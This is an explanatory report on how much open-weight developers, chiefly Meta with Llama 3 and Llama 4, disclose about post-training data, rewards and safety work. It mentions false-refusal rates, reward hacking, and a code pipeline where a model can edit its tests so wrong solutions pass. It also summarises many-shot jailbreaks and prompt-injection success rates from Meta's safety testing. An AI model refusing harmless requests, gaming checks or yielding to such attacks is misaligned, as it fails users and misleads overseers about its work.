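# What open-weight model technical reports disclose about their post-training

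## What post-training involves and what a report can say about it

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI have all released such models. The developer usually publishes a document with the weights. It may be a technical report, which describes how the developer built and tested the model, or a model card, which is shorter and covers intended use, evaluation and risks. Sometimes it is only a blog post. Anyone who wants to know how the developer made the model depends largely on that document, because the weights are numbers that do not show which data or methods produced them.

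Training has two parts, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge body of text, most of it from the web, through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference between base and post-trained models with one prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

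Post-training is all the training that comes after the model has learned to predict text from its main corpus. The more it contributes to a model's abilities, the more a gap in the published account of it matters. The 2023 paper *LIMA* argues that a model gains almost all its knowledge and ability in pre-training, and that post-training mostly teaches it a format for interacting with users. Lambert thinks this view already understated post-training, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. The second version of OLMoE, a small model from the Allen Institute, had new post-training but largely the same pre-training, and its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

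### Learning from examples and preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss (the quantity that training makes smaller) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to $y_t$ at that position. Logarithms are natural throughout. Pre-training uses the same loss, but in SFT developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts.

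SFT datasets have grown much larger. By Lambert's figures, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for the field, was trained on about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly generated by other models such as GPT-4o. A developer that reports only the number of examples therefore omits who or what wrote the responses, which is more informative. Developers of reasoning models often start with a small SFT set of worked solutions, known as cold-start data, before reinforcement learning.

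People often find it easier to recognise a better response than to write one, and collecting preference data takes advantage of this. A rater, either a person or a language model, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue, and the rater picks a response that explains Rayleigh scattering over one that attributes the colour to light meeting "the atmosphere and stuff".

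From many such choices the developer can train a reward model, commonly a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single score. The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a formula for paired comparisons in which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

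where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $r_\phi(x, y)$ for its score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points it drops to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 it rises to 2.13. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so a developer that reports a cut-off score without releasing the reward model has given a number that nobody else can use.

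Rejection sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. The model generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the best for another round of SFT. A fixed check, such as whether the final answer to an arithmetic problem is correct, can replace the reward model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains on the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model. Its starting point is the goal that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also pursues: a high reward, less a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage. For any reward $r$ the best possible model has a known form,

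$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

in which $\pi^*$ is that best model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the sum of two logarithms, one of the ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that response and one of $Z(x)$. The reward-model loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss for one pair. With $q(y)$ short for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, it is

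$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log q(y_c) - \log q(y_r)]\big)$$

As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $y_c$ is the chosen response, and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The ratio $q(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. Before the first update, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The loss falls to 0.63 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and to 0.41 if $\beta$ is 0.5, so the same data can push a model quite differently depending on $\beta$.

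### Reinforcement learning and distillation

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses during training, a reward function scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey of the field on the distinction between off-policy learning, which uses text from elsewhere, and on-policy learning, which uses the model's own current output. The distinction also matters for disclosure. If a developer releases an SFT set or a file of preference pairs, outsiders have the exact text the model learned from. In reinforcement learning, the responses are generated during the run, and to produce similar ones an outsider needs the starting weights, the prompts, the reward function and the settings.

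Many open-weight developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or some variant of it. DeepSeek introduced the algorithm as a cheaper relative of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

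Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the advantage, which determines whether training raises or lowers the response's probability and how strongly.

If a model gives four responses to a mathematics problem and only the first and last are correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If only the first response were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response would get +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, no response is better than another, so the group provides no training signal.

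The advantages enter an objective that training makes larger:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)$ compares the current probability of response $y_i$ with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the model that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so moving it much further on a single batch does not improve the objective. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the distance from the reference model, and $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty.

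"We used GRPO" could describe any of several procedures, even to a reader who knows the formula. Some developers drop the division by the standard deviation because it inflates the advantages on problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Lambert points out that dropping it also reduces the weight on a rare success on a hard problem, which may be just what the model should learn from. Developers must also choose how to average over tokens. In a small script of Lambert's with one response of four tokens and one of seven, averaging within each response first gives each token a gradient of 0.25 in the short response and 0.14 in the long one, while two other common schemes give every token the same gradient. No one could tell from the finished weights which scheme the developer had picked.

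The reward can come from a rule or from a model. A rule-based reward comes from a fixed check, in which a program compares the final answer with the known one, or compiles the code and runs tests on it. Reinforcement learning with such rewards is also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model-based reward comes from a reward model, or from a language model that judges outputs by written instructions, and it can cover qualities that no simple check captures, such as helpfulness or tone. Its weakness is reward hacking, where the model in training gains reward in ways the designers did not intend. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) gave this as a reason for not using neural reward models for reasoning tasks.

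Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. It is best known as a way to make a small model from a large one, but Zhao and colleagues regard it more broadly as a way to transfer behaviour from one stage or model to the next. Recent recipes support this view. Lambert credits Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash with first describing a pattern that several developers have since adopted: run general SFT, train separate specialist models for different fields, then distil all the specialists into one student. Developers also repeat stages and change their order, so a list of methods without their sequence is an incomplete description of a recipe.

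### What a developer can publish

A full recipe is everything someone would need to repeat a training run. A developer can release or withhold almost any part of it separately.

| Item | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Run the model, test it, train it further |
| Base weights | Try a different post-training recipe from the same starting point |
| Intermediate checkpoints (weights from partway through) | Measure what each stage changed |
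| Prompts | See which tasks and languages the training covered, and generate new responses |
| Responses, with any rankings | Repeat SFT or DPO on the same text |
| Reward models | Score new responses as the developer did |
| Judge instructions | Rebuild a reward that depends on a language model's verdicts |
| Settings (learning rate, $\beta$, group size, number of steps) | Run the algorithm in the same way |
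| Code | Check the details that formulas leave open |
| Prose account | Learn which stages there were, in what order and for what reason |

The history of DPO suggests that the settings listed in the table matter. The DPO paper described the full method in May 2023, but by Lambert's account it led to no clearly influential model until that autumn, when developers found that it worked with a much lower learning rate. Code matters too, because small differences in implementation can change the results. In the example with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, a program that divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation, a common convention in statistics, gets 0.58 instead of the 0.5 in the text above, and advantages of ±0.87 instead of ±1.

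The term "open weights" covers only the first row of the table. "Open source" covers more, at least under the Open Source AI Definition, adopted in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body behind the standard definition of open-source software. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the OSI calls "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". That includes the origin of all the data, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get any of it that is public or for sale. The definition makes no exception for post-training, so it applies to preference labels as well as web pages. According to the OSI's comparison with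 open weights, intermediate checkpoints are welcome but optional.

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, developers must share the data they can lawfully pass on but may describe in detail what they cannot share, such as medical records, according to the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. When volunteers tried out the definition, the Allen Institute's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, and Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Bruce Schneier objected in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (Schneier on Security) that training data is the source code of a neural network and that a definition which lets developers keep it secret makes no sense. The OSI answers that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to the few fields where all the data is free to share.

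People also disagree over whether openness comes in degrees. Stefano Maffulli, director of the Open Source Initiative, described open source at two conferences in 2025 as a threshold that a system either meets or fails (Open Source Initiative, *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, 2025). Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, prefers a spectrum and puts Nvidia's Nemotron models in the middle of it, since Nvidia releases much of their data but not all. The threshold is clearer for labelling products, but the spectrum is more useful for describing what developers disclose about post-training, because nearly all the large developers' documents would fall on the same side of the threshold despite differing enormously in content.

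### Four questions for each document

Those differences come out if one puts the same four questions to every document.

1. Which stages did the developer run, and in what order?
2. Which data went into each stage, how much of it, and from where? The source may be paid annotators, public datasets, the developer's own users or another model.
3. Which rewards did the developer use? A full answer names the rules, reward models or judges and explains how the developer combined them.
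4. Which safety steps did the developer take? Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one thing and testing it for dangerous abilities before release is another, and a document can be long on one and nearly empty on the other.

An answer of "not mentioned" does not mean that something wasn't done. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, for instance, gives the number of prompts in the reinforcement learning stage as 31,000, but Lambert notes that it does not document whether any of them had been used in an earlier stage. Xiaomi described distillation from several specialist teachers in the MiMo-V2 work but did not give their number, so a detail can be missing even for a step that the developer reports using.

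An omission is stronger evidence in a detailed report than in a brief one. If a developer lists every stage with its data and settings but doesn't mention safety training, that is at least weak evidence that there was little of it. The same omission in a two-page blog post is no evidence. An explicit denial is much better evidence, as when DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, with no SFT beforehand.

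## Meta: a detailed report for Llama 3, a blog post for Llama 4

Meta answered most of those four questions for Llama 3 but few of them for Llama 4. In July 2024, Meta's Llama Team published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a long paper with detailed sections on post-training and safety. Meta released the weights at the same time for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. These are the Llama 3.1 models, but the paper calls them Llama 3. In April 2025, Meta published a model card for Llama 4 and a blog post with a few paragraphs on post-training.

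### Six rounds of ranking, sampling and training

Meta kept the Llama 3 method simple on purpose. It chose SFT, rejection sampling and DPO because more complex reinforcement learning algorithms, it writes, tend to be less stable and harder to scale. A round of post-training went like this:

1. Annotators talked with several Llama models and ranked pairs of responses.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the rankings it had so far, starting from the base model's weights.
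3. The latest chat model wrote between 10 and 30 responses to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model picked the best one.
4. Meta ran SFT on the base model with these winning responses, a large amount of synthetic data and a little that people had curated.
5. It ran DPO on the result, mostly with the newest rankings.

Then the annotators got the improved models to talk to, and the cycle began again. There were six rounds in all.

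The two responses to each prompt came from different models, which Meta had trained on different data or with different recipes so that their strengths would vary. Annotators rated how strongly they preferred one response on a four-step scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". They could then edit the preferred response or tell the model how to improve it, so some prompts have three responses, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. For both reward modeling and DPO, Meta used only pairs from the top two steps of the scale.

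Llama 3's reward model uses the same loss as Llama 2's but drops the margin term, which required a larger score gap when the annotator's preference was stronger. Meta found that the term helped less as the data grew. For DPO, Meta relied on recent rankings because the ranked responses came from the best models of the previous rounds and so resembled what the model in training would write. This gives DPO some of the benefit of on-policy learning without a reinforcement learning loop.

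For the largest models, SFT ran for 8,500 to 9,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Meta gives no batch size, so nobody can convert the steps into a number of examples. DPO used the same learning rate, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and two changes to the standard loss. Meta left out the formatting tokens that mark where a message begins and ends. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once, and Meta suspects that this is why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. It also added a term that rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability:

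$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - 0.2\,\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The standard loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write the response people preferred. In the earlier example, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss would still be 0.63 if the chosen response had dropped to half its old probability and the rejected one to an eighth. The added term gives the two cases different total losses, because it falls by 0.14 when the chosen response doubles in probability, as it did in that example, and rises by 0.14 when it halves. The formula above adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the response, but Meta's wording would also fit an average over tokens, which would make the term 284 times weaker for a typical response of 284 tokens. A reader would have to look up the earlier work by Pang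 and colleagues that Meta cites as similar to find out which is right.

Meta also tried on-policy algorithms such as PPO. It reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. It gives no scores for the comparison and does not describe the PPO runs, so readers can't easily tell how big the difference was or how much effort Meta put into tuning PPO.

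At the reward model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta also trained several versions of the model with different data or settings and averaged their weights. It does not disclose how many versions it used.

### Where the data came from

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* breaks down both the human preference data and the SFT data by type.

| Type of data | Share of preference comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
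|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 52.66% |
| Code | 6.93% | 14.89% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 21.19% |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 3.01% |
| Exam-like questions | none listed | 8.14% |
| Long documents | none listed | 0.11% |

The great majority of human rankings covered general conversation. The SFT data leans much further towards code and reasoning, where some of the checking can be done with a program or a known answer. Long-document examples, in the last row, are only 0.11% of the SFT examples but about 5% of the tokens, because they average about 38,000 tokens each against 846 for the whole set. Meta chose roughly this share of long examples after testing several, and says that without any, the model lost much of the long-context ability it had gained in pre-training.

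The table covers only what Meta calls its "helpfulness" mix, without the safety data, and it gives no totals, though the model cards include some. In its card for the first Llama 3 models, from April 2024, Meta reported over 10 million human-annotated examples in the fine-tuning data. In its card for the July models, *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta reported over 25 million synthetic examples but did not count the human-annotated ones. Meta also wrote in the July card that it tuned the models with SFT and RLHF, which would lead most readers to assume a reinforcement learning loop that is not in the paper.

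The paper gives much more detail about synthetic code. Meta built a code expert by branching off from the main pre-training run and continuing on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. After post-training, this expert helped collect annotations and wrote the candidate responses to coding prompts. Llama 3 and the expert then generated over 2.7 million synthetic examples for SFT. If all of them went into a single mix in which code made up 14.89%, the mix held at least 18 million examples, which is in the same range as the card's 25 million. This check is rough because Meta repeated some sources several times and cut others down.

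About a million of the coding examples came from a procedure that Meta calls execution feedback. The 8B and 70B models improved a great deal when they trained on the output of a larger model, but the 405B model gained nothing from its own output and could even get worse. It needed some outside evidence of which answers were right. The procedure supplied it in these steps:

1. The model reads random snippets of code and writes programming problems that they suggest.
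2. It solves each problem in a given language and explains its thinking in comments.
3. A parser and a linter, programs that detect errors without running the code, check the solution.
4. The model writes unit tests, which run together with the solution in an isolated environment.
5. If any check fails, the model gets the error messages and revises its answer.

Only dialogues that passed every check went into SFT. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but corrected in revision, so the data includes examples of debugging. The same model writes the tests and the solutions, and after a failure it may change the test instead of the code, so a wrong solution can pass. Meta acknowledges that the process does not ensure complete correctness.

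Another 1.2 million examples came from backtranslation, for tasks such as documentation where running the code is a poor test of quality. Llama 3 explained existing code and then tried to recreate it from the explanation alone. The model scored the result against the original, and Meta kept the highest-scoring examples. Meta also had Llama 3 translate programs from common languages such as Python into less common ones such as PHP, and checked that the translations compiled and ran.

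Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to judge coding answers from rejection sampling, which often mix prose with code fragments that will not run. Each answer could earn one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only those that earned both. Benchmark scores fell because the filter removed too many of the hard prompts, so Meta revised the answers to the hardest ones until they passed.

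Meta filtered all the SFT data further. It used rules to target patterns the models overused, such as emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. An example counted as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if Llama 3 gave it the maximum score, which was three points for general English (accuracy, instruction following and tone) and two for code. The two methods often disagreed, but accepting examples that met either criterion recovered the most good examples in an internal test. Meta measured difficulty by the number of separate intentions that Llama 3 70B found in the prompt and by a direct rating from Llama 3. Finally, it grouped similar dialogues, ranked them by quality times difficulty, and went down the ranking, dropping any that were too similar to one it had already kept.

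The paper covers other abilities in varying detail. It gives an exact breakdown of the multilingual SFT data: 44.2% from existing language-processing datasets, several of which Meta names, 34.6% translated reasoning problems, 18.8% rejection-sampled responses and 2.4% human annotations. For mathematics, Meta kept generated solutions that reached the correct answer, then used reward models that judge individual steps to remove those with faulty reasoning. For tool use, it skipped rejection sampling, which had brought no gain, and asked annotators to compare single messages instead of whole answers.

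To reduce false statements, Meta tried to teach Llama 3 to decline questions it would get wrong, without trying to add new facts. Meta used Llama 3 to write a question about a passage from the pre-training data, answer it several times, and judge the answers against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 generated a refusal, and Meta trained the model on it.

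### Safety training and its price in refusals

Meta tuned Llama 3 against two measures. The violation rate is how often the model gives a response that breaks a safety policy, and the false refusal rate is how often it declines a harmless request. The second measure is needed because a model that always refuses would have a perfect violation rate but be useless. To measure both, Meta wrote adversarial prompts, including jailbreaks, and borderline prompts that sound harmful but aren't, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. The test sets contain over 4,000 prompts for each capability or language.

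The training data has the same two parts. Most of it came from people working for outside vendors, and Meta found errors and inconsistencies in it, particularly where the safety policy was subtle. Meta built AI-assisted tools for quality control and used models to generate more adversarial prompts, for instance by mutating existing prompts to reflect new kinds of attack. It also wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals and used a classifier and human editors to make the safety data follow it.

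Meta mixed safety examples with the ordinary data in both SFT and DPO. For riskier topics, it raised the ratio of borderline to adversarial examples so that the model would not learn to avoid the topic altogether. The 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70B to be comparably safe. In DPO, pairs worked particularly well when the two responses were nearly unrelated in an embedding space, which represents texts as points so that similar ones lie close together. Meta ran many experiments to find the right mix for each model size. It published a chart of the results for different mixes, but not the proportions it finally used.

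English safety training did not carry over well to other languages, so each needed its own data. An attacker can also fill a long prompt with dozens of examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and the model may then follow the pattern. Meta added SFT data in which the model behaves safely after such a prompt, and reports that this largely neutralised attacks with up to 256 examples.

On Meta's own tests, the 405B model had a much lower violation rate than a competing open model but refused more harmless prompts. Meta did not name the competing models because the benchmarks are internal and, as it acknowledges, outsiders cannot reproduce the results. The comparison should therefore count for less than anything in the paper that others can check using the released weights.

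Readers can check Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta made from the 8B model and released with its weights. It reads prompts, responses or both, and flags 13 categories of hazard plus abuse of code-running tools. In English, filtering only responses cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%. Filtering only prompts cut violations by 76% but raised false refusals by 95%. Filtering both cut violations by 86% and roughly doubled false refusals. These are relative changes, so false refusals may still be rare after doubling, but they suggest that filtering responses is the better starting point for a developer worried about over-refusal.

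Meta also tested whether Llama 3 would help attackers. In a cybersecurity study, 62 Meta employees, half experts and half novices, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and another with both the internet and the 405B model. The model gave neither group a significant advantage. For chemical and biological weapons, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, some with Llama 3 and some without. Specialists scored the plans, and Meta found no significant difference. Meta mentions calculating the sample size it needed but doesn't say how many teams took part. In other tests, the 405B model complied with 10.4% of malicious prompts involving code-running tools, and 21.7% of prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads) succeeded against it.

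### What the Llama 3 paper leaves out

With all this detail, the method is clear enough to imitate but not to repeat.

| Stage | What Meta published | What a repeat would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Loss, starting point, rule for dropping weak preferences | The rankings, learning rate, number of steps |
| Rejection sampling | 10 to 30 responses per prompt | The prompts, the system prompts that set the style |
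| SFT | Learning rate, number of steps, shares by type | The examples, batch size |
| DPO | Learning rate, $\beta$, weight of the added term | The pairs, number of steps, batch size |
| Averaging | The stages where it took place | Number of versions, weight of each |
| Safety | Methods and kinds of data | Amounts, proportions, written policies |

Meta released neither the datasets nor the reward model, so outsiders cannot tell which examples would fall in the top quarter of the reward model's scores. Meta also used Llama 3 as a judge at many points in the pipeline, but the paper summarizes the judging criteria in a few words and omits the full instructions.

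Meta discloses even less about the annotators. It mentions its vendors but does not name them, and says it wrote annotation guidelines but does not publish them. It does not say how many annotators there were, where they were located or what they were paid. The guidelines would help explain the model's behaviour, because they defined what counted as "better" in the preference data.

Llama 3.1's licence allows people to train other models on its outputs, as long as the name of any such model they distribute begins with "Llama". This is a partial substitute for disclosure, because outsiders can copy much of what post-training produced without knowing how Meta produced it.

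### Llama 4: the order reversed

Meta announced two models, Scout and Maverick, in its blog post *The Llama 4 herd* (5 April 2025). Both are mixtures of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network. Each token uses 17 billion parameters, out of 109 billion in Scout and 400 billion in Maverick. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training, but did not release its weights.

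The new pipeline was light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta had thus centred it on a kind of training it passed over for Llama 3. Meta writes that it learned SFT and DPO can constrain a model too tightly, so that it explores less during reinforcement learning and ends up less accurate, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. With a method such as GRPO, which compares the responses in a group, the model has little to learn from if SFT has made those responses nearly alike.

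To keep SFT light, Meta had Llama models judge the difficulty of the data and "removed more than 50% of our data tagged as easy". This could mean over half of all the data or over half of the easy part. The first reading seems more likely, because Meta later writes that it pruned 95% of the SFT data for Behemoth, as opposed to 50% for the smaller models. Meta doesn't give the total, so readers can't tell how much data remained.

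For reinforcement learning, Meta used harder prompts, alternating between training the model and using it to keep only prompts of medium or high difficulty for the current model. The final DPO stage dealt with what Meta calls corner cases of response quality. For Behemoth, Meta estimated prompt difficulty from the model's success over repeated attempts, made the prompts gradually harder, and mixed different skills in each batch. It also varied the system instructions to preserve the model's ability to follow them. A new system that ran the parts of training asynchronously made training about ten times as efficient.

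Meta does not name the reinforcement learning algorithm, but it filtered out prompts with "zero advantage" during Behemoth's training, which suggests GRPO or something close to it. Meta also does not say whether the rewards came from rules, a reward model or a judge. This is the most serious omission in a recipe built around reinforcement learning, because the reward determines what the model learns. Meta also leaves out the learning rates, the number of steps, and whether the cycle ran once or several times, as it did for Llama 3.

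The blog post presents distillation from Behemoth as a main reason for the quality of the smaller models. This distillation happened mostly during pre-training, when Maverick trained on Behemoth's probabilities for the next token as well as the actual next token. The balance between the two shifted during training, but Meta gives neither the formula nor the schedule. Meta credits distillation from Behemoth for both released models in its list of highlights, but the technical passage covers only Maverick.

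The Llama 4 blog post has one substantive sentence on safety training, which says that Meta applied a range of techniques, including "the right level of safety data at each stage". It also describes GOAT, an automated red-teaming tool that imitates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns, and says that test results go back into post-training. But it gives no violation or false refusal rates like those for Llama 3. The most specific figures are about politics. Meta reports that the model refuses to answer on under 2% of debated political and social topics, down from 7% in Llama 3.3, and gives strongly slanted answers half as often. It does not explain which data or rewards caused these changes. Meta also leaves some of the work to whoever runs the model. Its developer documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, suggests a system prompt to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language.

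The model card adds little on post-training. The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of generative AI models, found only an assurance in the Llama 4 documents that the fine-tuning data met high quality standards, and only code for running the model in the code repository. In April 2024 Meta had stated that no user data went into pre-training or fine-tuning, but the Llama 4 card says the pre-training data included public posts from Instagram and Facebook and people's interactions with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI.

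Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scored the Llama 4 disclosures item by item in its *Meta Transparency Report*. Meta gets no points for the sources of human or synthetic data, instructions to data workers, their pay, the stages of training or the training code. It does get one for listing the abilities it optimised in post-training. The zero for stages is a little harsh, because Meta's blog post names three post-training stages in order. The scorers wrote that there was no information, yet they cite the same post elsewhere to credit Meta for disclosing distillation. However, their rule requires a clear and complete description, which the post doesn't give. Meta had also become less open about hardware. It had once disclosed using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), but for 2025 it gave only the type of chip.

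Meta does not appear to have followed the blog post with a full report. In January 2026, outsiders compiled the public information into a paper, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Its title is nearly the same as that of Meta's post, but it includes a notice that Meta did not publish it. Its abstract lists the same three post-training stages as the blog post.

### The chat variant on LMArena

One of the headline results in the Llama 4 announcement was Maverick's score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, and nobody could download that version.

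LMArena's operators objected within days. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customized model's comparisons, changed their rules and added the public version of Maverick to the ranking. In the comparisons, the customized model tended to give long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version ranked far lower, behind the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, AI News reported. A user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* found it in 32nd place.

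Meta replied that it often experiments with variants and that this one was optimised for conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But it also points out that readers had no indication that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

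The two versions presumably differed only in post-training, since both were called Maverick and Meta described the variant as tuned for chat. If so, a change in post-training alone moved the model from near the top of the ranking to far down it. Meta has not described the data or rewards behind that change, and without the variant's weights nobody else can work them out by comparing the two models.

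### From Llama to Muse

Meta has not released another Llama generation since Llama 4. Besides Llama 3 and Llama 4, Meta's *Llama 4* documentation page lists only newer models named Muse. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta rebuilt its AI work under Alexandr Wang and at first seemed to be keeping the new models proprietary.

On 10 August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on a user's own computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The Llama 3.1 licence had required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and had required products built on the model to display the words "Built with Llama". In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change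 as an improvement on the earlier "janky" licences.

According to Verdict's summary of Meta's account, Glimmer was trained in three phases. In pre-training, it learned from the output probabilities of a larger model, Muse Spark, on a similar mix of data. A middle phase added longer texts and more material on agents and reasoning. Post-training combined SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. The training covered general tasks, reasoning, coding and work as an agent. Meta also says it assessed the model under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework before releasing the weights.

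In August 2026, even an outsider who knew every setting could not have repeated the first phase, because it depends on Muse Spark, whose weights Meta had not released. Wang has said that Muse Spark 1.2 will have an open-weight release. That would let outsiders distil from a teacher in the same family, but it would not give them the data or rewards used to train that teacher.

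## Google: named methods and few quantities in the Gemma reports

Google names the post-training methods it uses for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, and usually cites a paper by its own researchers, but it gives hardly any numbers. Meta, by contrast, described the Llama 3 procedure step by step and gave some of the settings. The Gemma Team has written a technical report for each of the four main generations since early 2024, and Google has released both base and post-trained weights for all of them.

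The first report, *Gemma* (2024), says that Google trained the model on human preferences with "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm" but gives no further details. Four months later, *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) reported that Google had fine-tuned the updated Gemma 1.1 models with a method called J-BOND. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes its algorithm only as similar to the one used for Gemma 1.1, so readers need *BOND* to learn what that earlier method was.

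### Gemma 2: an unnamed teacher and a very large reward model

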